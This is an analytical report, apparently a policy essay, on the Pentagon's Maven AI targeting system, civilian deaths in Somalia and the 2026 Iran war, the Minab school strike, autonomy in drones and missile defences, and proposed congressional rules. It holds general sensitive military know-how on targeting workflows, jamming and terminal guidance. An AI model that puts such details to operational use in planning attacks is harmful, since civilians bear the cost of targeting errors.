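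Even simple detection could have lethal consequences. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most surveillance was focused on the compound when Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, said he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. As far as the account shows, the software only pointed out the vehicle. But that gave the commander another decision to make during the raid and, if Barakat is right, the commander mistakenly ordered an attack on civilians.

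The later Maven Smart System, which the Army developed partly through its Scarlet Dragon exercises, also nominates targets and matches them with weapons. In a March 2026 video, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, showed how the system moves possible targets into a "workflow" for military leaders (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, CNN, 2026). Anthropic's language model Claude ranks the targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026).

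A commander still gives the approval, but a lawyer who starts with a finished justification may be less likely to notice a missing fact than one who has to write the justification.

Military Times describes Maven as an answer to information overload. In the video, Stanley instead emphasised that people had been moving detections by hand among eight or nine systems. That work would have slowed down even a command with only one drone.

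In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure its funding. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, says that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. "Supported" could mean anything from nominating a target to showing it on a map, so the number is better evidence of how widely the military used Maven than of Maven's role in choosing targets.

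### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

If Maven made targeting more accurate, one might expect fewer civilian deaths per strike after it arrived. Shabibi looked for this effect in Somalia by comparing Airwars' records for the two years before December 2017 with those for the two years after. Airwars and The Intercept published the analysis in November 2026, and Bot Mutiny summarised the figures:

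| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The third row is simple division. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths would therefore be expected from the larger number of strikes, and the other 19 come from the higher number of deaths per strike.

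Looser rules explain most of the increase in strikes better than Maven does. The Intercept (2019) reported that President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities in March 2017, which lifted Obama-era restrictions. Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes.

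US strikes in Somalia increased after Trump's order. Amnesty International counted 14 in 2016, according to the Mail & Guardian, then 34 in the last nine months of 2017 and 47 in 2018, SpaceWar reported. The rate hardly changed in Maven's first year, from about 3.8 strikes a month to 3.9, but jumped to 12 a month in early 2019. Neither Trump's order nor Maven's arrival explains why the jump came then, although software that improved gradually could have contributed.

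Strikes in Somalia have followed the president's policy much more closely than the spread of Maven. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* reports 219 strikes in Trump's first term, 51 in Joe Biden's four years and at least 190 in less than a year and a half of Trump's second term. Strikes fell by more than three-quarters under Biden, even though the Pentagon was expanding Maven at the time.

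The increase in deaths per strike is harder to explain, but the evidence for it is weaker. One in seven of the earlier strikes is about nine strikes, and one in five of the later ones is about 31. Even if the risk of harming civilians had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap that large roughly a quarter of the time. Looser rules could also have made each strike more dangerous. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes a separate investigation of 884 air operations, also based on Airwars data. That investigation linked the civilian toll to the rules on authorising strikes and on how much civilian harm commanders could accept.

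The death counts are disputed. The US military accepts that it has killed six civilians in Somalia over the years, while Airwars has recorded 103 incidents that may have killed up to 170, according to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي*. Shabibi's use of minimum figures makes exaggeration less likely, but local reporting may still have improved between the two periods.

Shabibi acknowledges most of these difficulties. The Intercept's version lists the looser rules and greater use of private contractors as other factors, and says the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The analysis is therefore weak evidence that Maven caused more deaths. But Shabibi also concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm in Somalia, which is a much safer claim. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company's technology was critical to protecting civilians. The Pentagon could test that claim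 by comparing strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, in the same months and under the same rules.

### Five thousand targets a day

In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson says that more than 179 data feeds flow into Maven. She says it could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models, including Claude, and 5,000 afterwards.

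CSET counted 179 data sources in 2024. If both numbers are accurate, Maven's capacity rose fivefold while the number of feeds hardly changed. The number of feeds is a crude measure of data volume, because one feed might carry video from a single drone camera and another the output of many satellites. Still, Manson attributes the increase in capacity to language models, not to additional data.

"Processing" a target could mean detecting an object, nominating it, matching it with a weapon, or taking it through human approval. GZERO Media says AI is speeding up the "find and fix" steps that come before anyone authorises a strike, so the 5,000 are probably objects that the system has located and prepared for a decision. The figure is unlikely to be a count of approvals and is certainly not a count of attacks.

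Language models mainly work with text, which may explain the increase. If Claude ranks targets and drafts justifications, as Military Times reports, the old limit of 1,000 may have come from the reading and writing each target required. Such a limit would resemble the backlog of air strike requests that Zelaya and Keeley described.

Manson also describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea of why the software had flagged them. This matches what Holbrook and colleagues found when people in their drone simulation could not check the evidence, and it shows that initial scepticism does not always prevent people from accepting targets this way.

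One targeter's story doesn't establish how common this is, whether the targets were correct, whether he was in an exercise or a war, or what his click did. It might have sent a target to a commander for approval, or only to another analyst for a closer look. A careful reviewer would also accept almost everything if the software were very accurate. Manson claims more broadly that people are losing the ability to verify targets because the process moves so fast. She has interviewed many people involved with Maven, so her judgement deserves more weight than the targeter's story alone, but it isn't a measurement of review time.

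### The pace of attacks on Iran

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and after three weeks the campaign settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to CSIS figures reported by Newsmax. The numbers for the days in between are less certain. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* (2026) gives more than 2,000 targets in six days, which would mean about 200 a day after the first day.

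At 500 targets a day, US forces attacked one every 2.9 minutes on average. At its claimed capacity of 5,000 a day, Maven would produce a target every 17 seconds. Each review can take longer than these intervals because many people can review targets at once. The table shows how many reviewers a command would need if each worked an eight-hour shift and was busy 70% of the time.

| Targets a day | Average interval | Reviewers needed at ten minutes each | Reviewers needed at one hour each |
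|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4.8 minutes | 9 | 54 |
| 500 | 2.9 minutes | 15 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 30 | 179 |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds | 149 | 893 |

A large headquarters could probably find the 90 people needed to give each of 500 targets a day a one-hour review. Finding the 893 needed for 5,000 targets a day would be much harder, and a single commander who had to approve that many could not seriously consider each one. But the command in Iran attacked no more than 500 targets on an ordinary day.

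Much of the review can also take place before the war. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the United States has compiled lists of targets over decades and that military lawyers examine them. Reviewers normally look at these planned targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A naval base that US forces attacked on the first day could therefore have received years of scrutiny, and a rocket launcher that appeared that morning only a few minutes.

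None of the public accounts gives the time officers spent on each target. The closest figure comes from a Bloomberg investigation summarised in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. In earlier conflicts, staff could spend hours preparing proposed target lists, including checking whether each target fitted the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven helped reduce much of that work to minutes. The review time per target can't be calculated from this without knowing how long the lists were. For example, ten minutes would average two minutes per target for a list of five, but six seconds for a list of 100.

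The pace of the campaign gives little support to the idea that data volume determines how many targets a military attacks. The busiest day was the first, when the Trump administration had ordered an overwhelming assault. The rate then fell by half or more, with no sign that the sensors were delivering less data. If Maven could really prepare 5,000 targets a day, something else must have limited the attacks, such as the supply of missiles and aircraft or the number of targets worth hitting. A heavy bombardment also did not require language models. The head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said it was twice the scale of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003, which came 14 years before Project Maven began.

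### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Military Times reported at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials, while Bloomberg reported that the strike killed 123 children. The Pentagon began an inquiry in March and has not published the results. In September 2026, officials familiar with the inquiry anonymously described its findings to Bloomberg, providing the best available account of what went wrong.

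The school building once stood inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It was walled off from the compound sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images. The school later had its own website and was active on social media.

At least one American analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. But the tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. People reviewed the building several times without updating its database entry.

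Someone had examined the site and understood what had changed, but the military failed to put a short note where it was needed. The failure therefore did not come from having too much data to examine. RAND found a similar problem in the Navy, where data sat in places its users could not reach. More analysts might have noticed the school again but still recorded it in the wrong system.

Several later checks could still have caught the mistake. One is target vetting, an optional procedure that tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone vetted the school. Teams that specialise in civilian harm also map a target's surroundings and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it, but no member of these teams reviewed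 the Minab site.

The Pentagon had made that kind of review less likely. In early 2025 it cut the staff of its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 40 to nine, according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*. By July 2026, Central Command had one person left doing this work.

The officials told Bloomberg that the order for a massive opening assault also shortened the time available to finalise targets. The administration chose this decision tempo. No incoming missile forced Central Command to attack the site that day, and the site was immobile.

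A basic check of every target need not have caused much delay. If it took five minutes to search public sources such as business listings for a site's current use, checking 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours of work, which 15 people could finish in one shift. One such listing included the school. These searches would not identify every civilian building, and secure networks might slow them down, but this estimate suggests that staffing and priorities were bigger obstacles than the size of the target list.

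#### Whether software contributed

Early reports blamed people. Former officials and others familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti in March that the compound had probably come from an old, human-made list. They said the military mostly used AI at the time for unknown or moving targets, so Maven had probably not discovered the site. But some of their account described usual practice, and they did not claim to know each step of this strike.

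The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September added that some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

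These accounts are compatible. People created the false entry and failed to correct it, and others then seem to have assumed that software would catch such errors. If Palantir is right about its responsibilities, they were relying on a check the company had never promised. This is automation bias even if Maven never recommended the school, because the staff treated the absence of a warning as evidence that the target was valid.

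After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the functions had already found some anomalies. They might have saved the school if they could have read the 2019 note or recent satellite images. But the same staff who trusted Maven to make a check it didn't make may trust the new functions too much, especially if they usually work.

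If the anonymous officials described the inquiry accurately, the Minab strike is good evidence that a hurried command can approve a target without an effective review. It does little to show that too much sensor data caused the failure. It is also not evidence about removing human approval, since nobody has reported that Maven launched the strike by itself.

#### What the Pentagon has not explained

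The public still doesn't know whether Maven nominated or ranked the school, or whether Claude drafted a legal justification for it. The Decoder says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, which could mean that it found new targets or chose from the old list. The Pentagon hasn't said who approved the strike, what evidence they opened or how long they spent on it.

Officials said the inquiry had been complete for months by September, according to 72news.ru's *Bloomberg назвало зависимость военных США от ИИ причиной удара по школе*. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported, citing CNN, that the Pentagon had delayed a separate intelligence review.

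A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack on the school. A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council had accomplished nothing for human rights and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The mission's finding concerns legal responsibility, so it does not establish what Maven contributed.

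### Testimony on verification, and the Pentagon's position

The school strike and Maven's speed led lawmakers to question the value of human approval. On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that a person's approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI helps to make. They warned that targeting might outpace people's ability to verify it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

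The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing was better suited to setting out the concern than to learning how officers review targets.

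Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee in the spring that "AI is not making lethal decisions". He added that the military follows the law and that humans decide. A Central Command spokesman told Bloomberg that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster". A defence official described Maven as a "better layer of protection" for civilians, according to The New Republic.

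Hegseth was describing who approves a strike, which does not answer the witnesses' question of whether that person can tell a good target from a bad one. Both could be right about the Minab strike, which a person presumably approved on the basis of a false database entry. The law makes commanders responsible for their decisions to attack but sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain they may use AI, Lyngaas reported.

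The claim that Maven protects civilians better is more useful because it can be tested. The Pentagon could plant schools and hospitals in a practice target list and compare how many Maven catches with how many a civilian-harm team catches. It might find that the two work best together, since software can search far more records than a small team and a specialist may know which records are out of date. That would be an argument against cutting the teams. Palantir's decision to add new checks after Minab suggests that the version Central Command used in February was not an adequate replacement for the teams.

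The Foreign Policy In Focus commentary criticises the lack of any requirement for a pause, an independent audit and a public account of what happened when an attack causes grave civilian harm. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) set out in *Questions for Congress* what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the safeguards for civilians.

In March, less than two weeks after the strike, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. A "yes" to the second question would not reveal much about how carefully the target was checked. Maven presumably records when an operator opens a target and when that person accepts it, so the Pentagon could probably say how long the verification took and which evidence the reviewer looked at.

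## Reasons militaries give for removing the human decision

As far as the public record shows, a person approved every strike in Gaza and Iran. These wars therefore cannot be used to test the last claim in the data argument, that overload eventually leads militaries to remove human approval. Better evidence comes from what the Pentagon writes about its plans and from the weapons that already attack without human approval.

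### The revised targeting doctrine

The US armed forces have a manual for joint targeting, the procedure they use to decide what to attack. The Pentagon approved a revised version in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg News reviewed the document, which is unclassified but not public, and reported on it in June.

A new chapter on the future of targeting envisages a move from the military's present systems, "in which a human initiates actions", to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If those actions include attacks, humans would supervise attacks instead of approving them. The published quotations don't make clear whether they do, since software that turns a drone's camera towards a suspicious truck also initiates an action.

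Another passage goes further, giving the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI as reasons that "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Neither reason is the volume of sensor data.

The manual does mention data volume elsewhere. One passage says that algorithms can analyse intelligence "at a scale and speed far exceeding human capacity", but this is in a warning against relying too much on AI without human oversight. In another, AI is expected to compare data from several platforms to check whether a piece of information is true, so extra data would help to catch mistakes. The Pentagon thus treats large amounts of data as a reason to have software do the analysis, while the case for complete autonomy is based on speed and rivalry.

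"Speed" can mean the time before an incoming weapon hits, for which the United States already has automatic defences, or the pace of decisions, if an enemy headquarters chooses its targets faster than an American one. When one side speeds up its decisions, it can leave the other with less time. Suppose two armies' artillery units each need ten minutes to answer enemy fire, including three minutes for an officer's approval. If one army cuts its total to four minutes, the other must also fire within four minutes or risk losing its guns. The three-minute approval now takes up three-quarters of the available time, although neither army has collected more data.

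The manual predicts that AI will shorten the "sensor to shooter cycle" and "increase the tempo of operations", and it also gives the speed of war as a reason to adopt more autonomy. If both sides reason this way, each adds to the speed that the other has to match.

The manual also cautions that relying on AI creates "serious moral and legal dilemmas" that call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, though it does not supply them. An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting reminds readers that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking". Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use.

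The manual now sets out the conditions under which the Pentagon might give up human approval, which makes it better evidence of the Pentagon's reasons than most outside commentary. Bloomberg called it the most explicit sign yet that the Pentagon is focused on removing humans from life-and-death decisions. That seems somewhat strong, since the chapter is about the future and its central sentence uses "may". A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision took several years and drew on exercises, wargames and an assessment of future threats. It is unclear whether the Iran war influenced it.

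A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The statement covers current systems, so it is compatible with a chapter about future ones. It is harder to reconcile with the automatic modes of Phalanx and Patriot. The official may not have counted these as AI, because they follow fixed rules that programmers wrote. In that case the statement could be accurate, but it would not cover those older weapons.

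### The January strategy and the June memorandum

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is mostly about adopting AI quickly. The department would become an "AI-first" force "across all components, from front to back", according to a January memo quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) highlights the strategy's call to adopt AI at "wartime speed". That phrase refers to how fast the Pentagon buys and fields software, which does not determine how long officers have to review each target.

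ARI interprets these documents as showing that two administrations shared the belief that moving slowly is worse than moving before the safety questions are resolved. If ARI is right, the Pentagon's main concern is falling behind a rival, and it would worry about this even if its analysts had no backlog.

In President Trump's memorandum on AI in national security, signed on 5 June 2026, the White House argues for faster adoption to protect American troops, strike precisely enough to reduce harm to civilians, and keep "technical overmatch" (a clear technological lead) over adversaries. It also complains that earlier administrations imposed too much bureaucracy and that competitors deploy autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. The complaint about competitors shows what the administration believes about them, but the memorandum gives no examples.

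The memorandum does not mention a surplus of sensor data, and it orders agencies to set up exchanges for sharing more data and AI models. It also does not call for removing human approval. Its requirements for AI include controllability, which it defines as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to take corrective action. A weapon that attacks unless a human supervisor intervenes could meet this definition, provided the supervisor can intervene in time.

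The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on lethal autonomous weapons also mentions rivalry, linking the American position to what competitors choose to do. Outsiders would find this reason difficult to test. An army that expects its enemy to remove human approval may do so first, and the enemy may then cite that decision as its own reason.

### Cheap weapons and scarce people

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave other reasons on 30 September 2026, when he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, he said that war was changing faster than the process that supports it, and that cheap computing and commercial manufacturing had spread "low-cost, high-precision strike". He added that the military needed "both quality and quantity".

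A memo of 30 November describes the command's mission in similar terms, with the aims of building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange" (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The cost exchange compares the price of a weapon with the price of what it destroys, or of what the enemy spends to stop it. If a drone costs $1,000 and the interceptor that shoots it down costs $100,000, the side that sends drones gains financially even if none hits its target.

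Neither aim requires a drone to choose its own target, since pilots can fly unmanned aircraft by remote control. But CSIS reported from Ukraine that each strike by a small piloted drone takes three to six people. At that rate, an army that wants 1,000 drones in the air at once needs 3,000 to 6,000 people. It can reduce that number only if each crew handles several drones, which requires software to do some of the crew's work.

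Army guidance from October calls for faster fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028, along with driverless combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. "Fires" is the military term for artillery, rockets and similar weapons. "Autonomous fires" could therefore include a launcher that drives and reloads itself, even if an officer selects every target.

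### What a drone decides after its operator marks a target

The war in Ukraine shows how lost communications and a shortage of pilots can each lead to some autonomy. Usually, a pilot watches video from a small attack drone and steers it into a vehicle by radio. The last seconds are the hardest because hills and buildings can block the signal as the drone descends, and the enemy may have put a jammer on or near the vehicle.

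A jammer close to the drone has a large advantage over a distant pilot. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot is ten kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 100 metres away, the jammer's signal at the drone is 10,000 times as strong. At 25 metres a second, the drone needs 12 seconds to fly the last 300 metres, and if it loses the pilot's commands at the start of that stretch, it will probably miss a moving vehicle.

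Terminal guidance software flies the drone through the last stretch before impact. The pilot finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen. The drone's computer stores that part of the picture, looks for the best match in each new frame, and steers to keep it centred until impact. The software controls the flight and identifies which pixels still belong to the vehicle, but a person has already chosen the target. Under the American directive this would be a semi-autonomous weapon, like a homing missile.

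The drone can still hit the wrong target. If the marked truck drives behind smoke and a similar truck comes out, the software may select the second truck as the best match. Once the link has failed, nobody can call off the drone if an ambulance pulls up beside the truck. An artillery shell cannot be recalled either, so terminal guidance does not remove the human decision any more than artillery does.

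Tracking is not enough when jamming covers a larger area. If the pilot loses the link five kilometres out, the drone flies for more than three minutes without commands, and the pilot may never have seen the target. The army can then abandon the mission, send the drone to a fixed location, or let software look for something to attack. Only the last option replaces the pilot's choice of target, and an army would want it mainly for moving targets.

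A shortage of pilots also pushes militaries toward removing the human decision, but more gradually. Terminal guidance takes over the most difficult flying, so an army can use pilots with less training. It does not greatly reduce the number of pilots needed, because someone must still find and mark a target for each drone. To fly several drones at once, a pilot would have to let software search for targets too, and might then approve the targets it selects or leave that decision to the software.

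Jamming also has a remedy that keeps the pilot in control. Both armies use drones that send video and receive commands through a thin trailing optical fibre, which radio jammers cannot affect. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

#### Evidence that machines have selected targets

There is much less public evidence that software chooses what to hit than that drones matter. The Straits Times reports that drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, but that includes drones that people flew by hand all the way to the target. The July 2026 attack on the gas station in Zaporizhzhia may be an example of software choosing a target, since the drone's software appears to have picked out the propane tanks itself. But one attack isn't enough to estimate how often such software picks the wrong target.

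To measure reliability, an investigator would need to know how many drones each side launched with target selection switched on, what they attacked, and how many found no target. Counting only the wrecks of drones that hit something would leave out most of the failures.

ARI points out that image-recognition software may perform badly in places that differ from its training images, so a model trained on overhead pictures of Houston would have trouble in Germany or Russia. The software can also assign high confidence to wrong identifications. A tracker following a truck that a pilot has just marked avoids much of this difficulty because it compares the truck with a picture taken seconds earlier in the same light and weather.

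### Testing the drivers against each other

If data volume were the main reason militaries remove human approval, approval should disappear first where they collect the most data. If time to impact or failed communication links mattered more, it should disappear first where operators have only seconds to respond or cannot communicate with the weapon, even if the weapon processes little data.

The table compares some of the cases in the public record, including the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives on it. ARI lists Harpy-type munitions among the weapons that have been able to select and engage targets for decades.

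| Case | Data available | Time or communications | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven in the Iran war | About 179 feeds | Minutes to years to examine a target | A person approves each strike, according to the Pentagon |
| Lavender in Gaza | Surveillance of most of 2.3 million people | No incoming weapon sets a deadline | A person approves, in about 20 seconds by one officer's account |
| Ship's close-in gun | Radar tracks of a few objects | About six seconds | The gun can fire unless a person stops it |
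| Patriot against ballistic missiles | Radar tracks of a few missiles | Too little time for a person to join in every step | The system fires unless a person stops it |
| Attack drone with terminal guidance | One camera | The radio link may fail near the target | A person marks the target and the drone finishes the attack |
| Harpy-type munition | Signals from nearby radars | Works without an operator guiding it | The munition picks a radar within the area people chose |

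The systems that handle the most data still require human approval for attacks, at least officially. The weapons that can attack without it handle little data by comparison, and several predate the camera drones whose video worried the US Air Force. This is evidence against data volume being the main reason for removing human approval.

ARI reaches a similar ranking through different reasoning. It lists three military advantages of autonomy: processing data, speeding up commanders' decisions, and letting a weapon keep operating when communications fail. It presents failed communications as the strongest reason for taking people out of the immediate decision. Its main example of data processing is Maven, which leaves the decision to people.

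ARI adds that mistakes are hardest to stop in the conditions where autonomy is most useful. For example, a drone that has lost its link cannot receive an order to turn back. A commander can limit the risk by restricting where and when the drone may search, as long as the commander knows that no civilians will enter the area.

### How the test could mislead

The comparison uses only a few cases, and secrecy affects which ones are available. A manufacturer can advertise a gun that fires automatically at missiles, but an intelligence headquarters that let software approve attacks on people would have strong reasons to hide it. The places with the most data are also among the most secret, so the public record could lack the cases that would support the argument that data volumes push militaries toward autonomous lethal decisions.

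The targets differ too. Guns and interceptors fire at missiles, and a Harpy attacks radars, which it can detect by their transmissions. Maven and Lavender dealt with buildings and people, which are harder to identify and which the law protects in more circumstances. Human approval may have survived in those cases because mistakes are more likely and more serious, rather than because large amounts of data put no pressure on militaries to remove it. Separating the two explanations would require a case with little data and little time in which the targets were people, or one with a great deal of data in which the targets were only missiles.

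Formal approval is also a crude measure. An officer who approves a target after 20 seconds counts the same in the table as one who studies it for an hour. If data overload leads militaries to shorten reviews but never to remove approval, the test will not detect its effect. Militaries may even prefer that outcome, since it gives them most of the speed of automation while keeping a person accountable for the attack.

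Data could also have an indirect effect. If more data leads to more targets, a commander who wants to strike them all may cite the speed of operations as a reason to drop human approval, and an official document would list only speed. The artillery example shows that operations can also speed up without extra data, so a reference to speed isn't enough to establish whether data was the cause.

Militaries may choose their official reasons to serve other purposes. A department asking Congress for money has more to gain from warning about China than from admitting that its databases are badly organised. Claims about rivals are also hard to check, while a claim about overload would invite questions about staffing. But American officers complained loudly about overload in the years before Maven, when they wanted money for software. Since they were willing to mention it then, its absence from the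 quoted case for complete autonomy is some evidence that overload is not a motive.

Comparing radio-controlled and fibre-optic drone units in Ukraine could provide a sharper test of why militaries adopt terminal guidance. Pilots in both kinds of unit can have the same camera, type of target and amount of video. If failed links are the main reason for terminal guidance, the radio units should adopt it much faster. If a shortage of skilled pilots matters more, both should adopt it. A difference in data volume could not explain either result. The comparison would need figures on which software each unit uses, and it could be skewed if commanders assign the two kinds of drone to different missions.

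### Limits that companies and regulators have tried to set

Suppliers can refuse to let a military use their software for certain purposes. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered a policy that would require companies to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive action against the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. The dispute was over reliability and who sets the limits, so a smaller data backlog would not have resolved it.

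The June memorandum orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that American forces depend on. A supplier can still decline a contract, but imposing a limit will be harder once the military is using its software.

The Pentagon's guidance on responsible AI is a weak restraint. In a review published in October, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. KJZZ reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample was small, ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. The Pentagon had also filled only three of ten positions in the office that teaches staff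 about the guidelines.

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for urgent defence. Five seconds could prevent some accidental launches, but the officer in Gaza who took about 20 seconds described his check as almost worthless. At five seconds each, one person could approve 720 targets an hour. A drone that has lost the link to its operator could not follow the rule, so commanders would need waivers in the situation that ARI considers the strongest argument for autonomy.

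### The Senate's provisions

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules for autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft would put the Pentagon's existing review process into law and repeat the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment". To meet that requirement, according to the Arms Control Association, weapons would have to let people supervise them, intervene, end an attack and take manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target.

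These rules would restrict how militaries use autonomous weapons without banning them or requiring a person to approve each attack. The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The only machine decisions this part of the bill bans outright are those to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. The draft would therefore mainly protect human supervision, which is a weaker safeguard than approval of each attack when people have little time or have grown used to software that is nearly always right.

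Read literally, the rules could be strictest where communications fail, because nobody can supervise or stop a drone that is out of contact. Congress or the Pentagon would have to decide whether a fail-safe, such as an order to crash harmlessly when the link is lost, is enough. Crashing would defeat the purpose of a weapon designed to keep operating without a link.

The record-keeping rule may be most useful for settling the argument about data, because logs of target choices, together with the draft's proposed database of failures and near misses, could show whether mistakes rise with the amount of data, the pace of decisions or the loss of a communications link. The committee also wants the Pentagon's operational testing office to test weapons against enemies who adapt, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

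Senators have also tried to influence the Pentagon's rewrite of its directive. A week after the June memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid change and asked how the Pentagon would reduce them if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

None of the Senate provisions had become law by early December 2026. The House passed its own defence bill in July, but a Senate motion to begin debate received too few votes to pass that month (50–46). MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, objected to the Iran war and to the bill's cost. The vote therefore doesn't show how senators regard the rules for autonomous weapons.

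Staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise in November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the new Congress must start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Jack Reed, who helped write the bill on which the committee based its weapons rules, is in line to chair the Senate committee. Failure this winter might therefore only delay the rules.

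The new command depends less on Congress. The Senate draft would authorise a similar one, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* calls its support in the final bill uncertain. National Law Review notes that the president can create a combatant command under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, although the Senate would have to confirm its commander. The November memo adds that the defense secretary can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not grant new ones. The Pentagon plans to have the command working by 1 October 2027, possibly before Congress passes any rules on how people must supervise its weapons.
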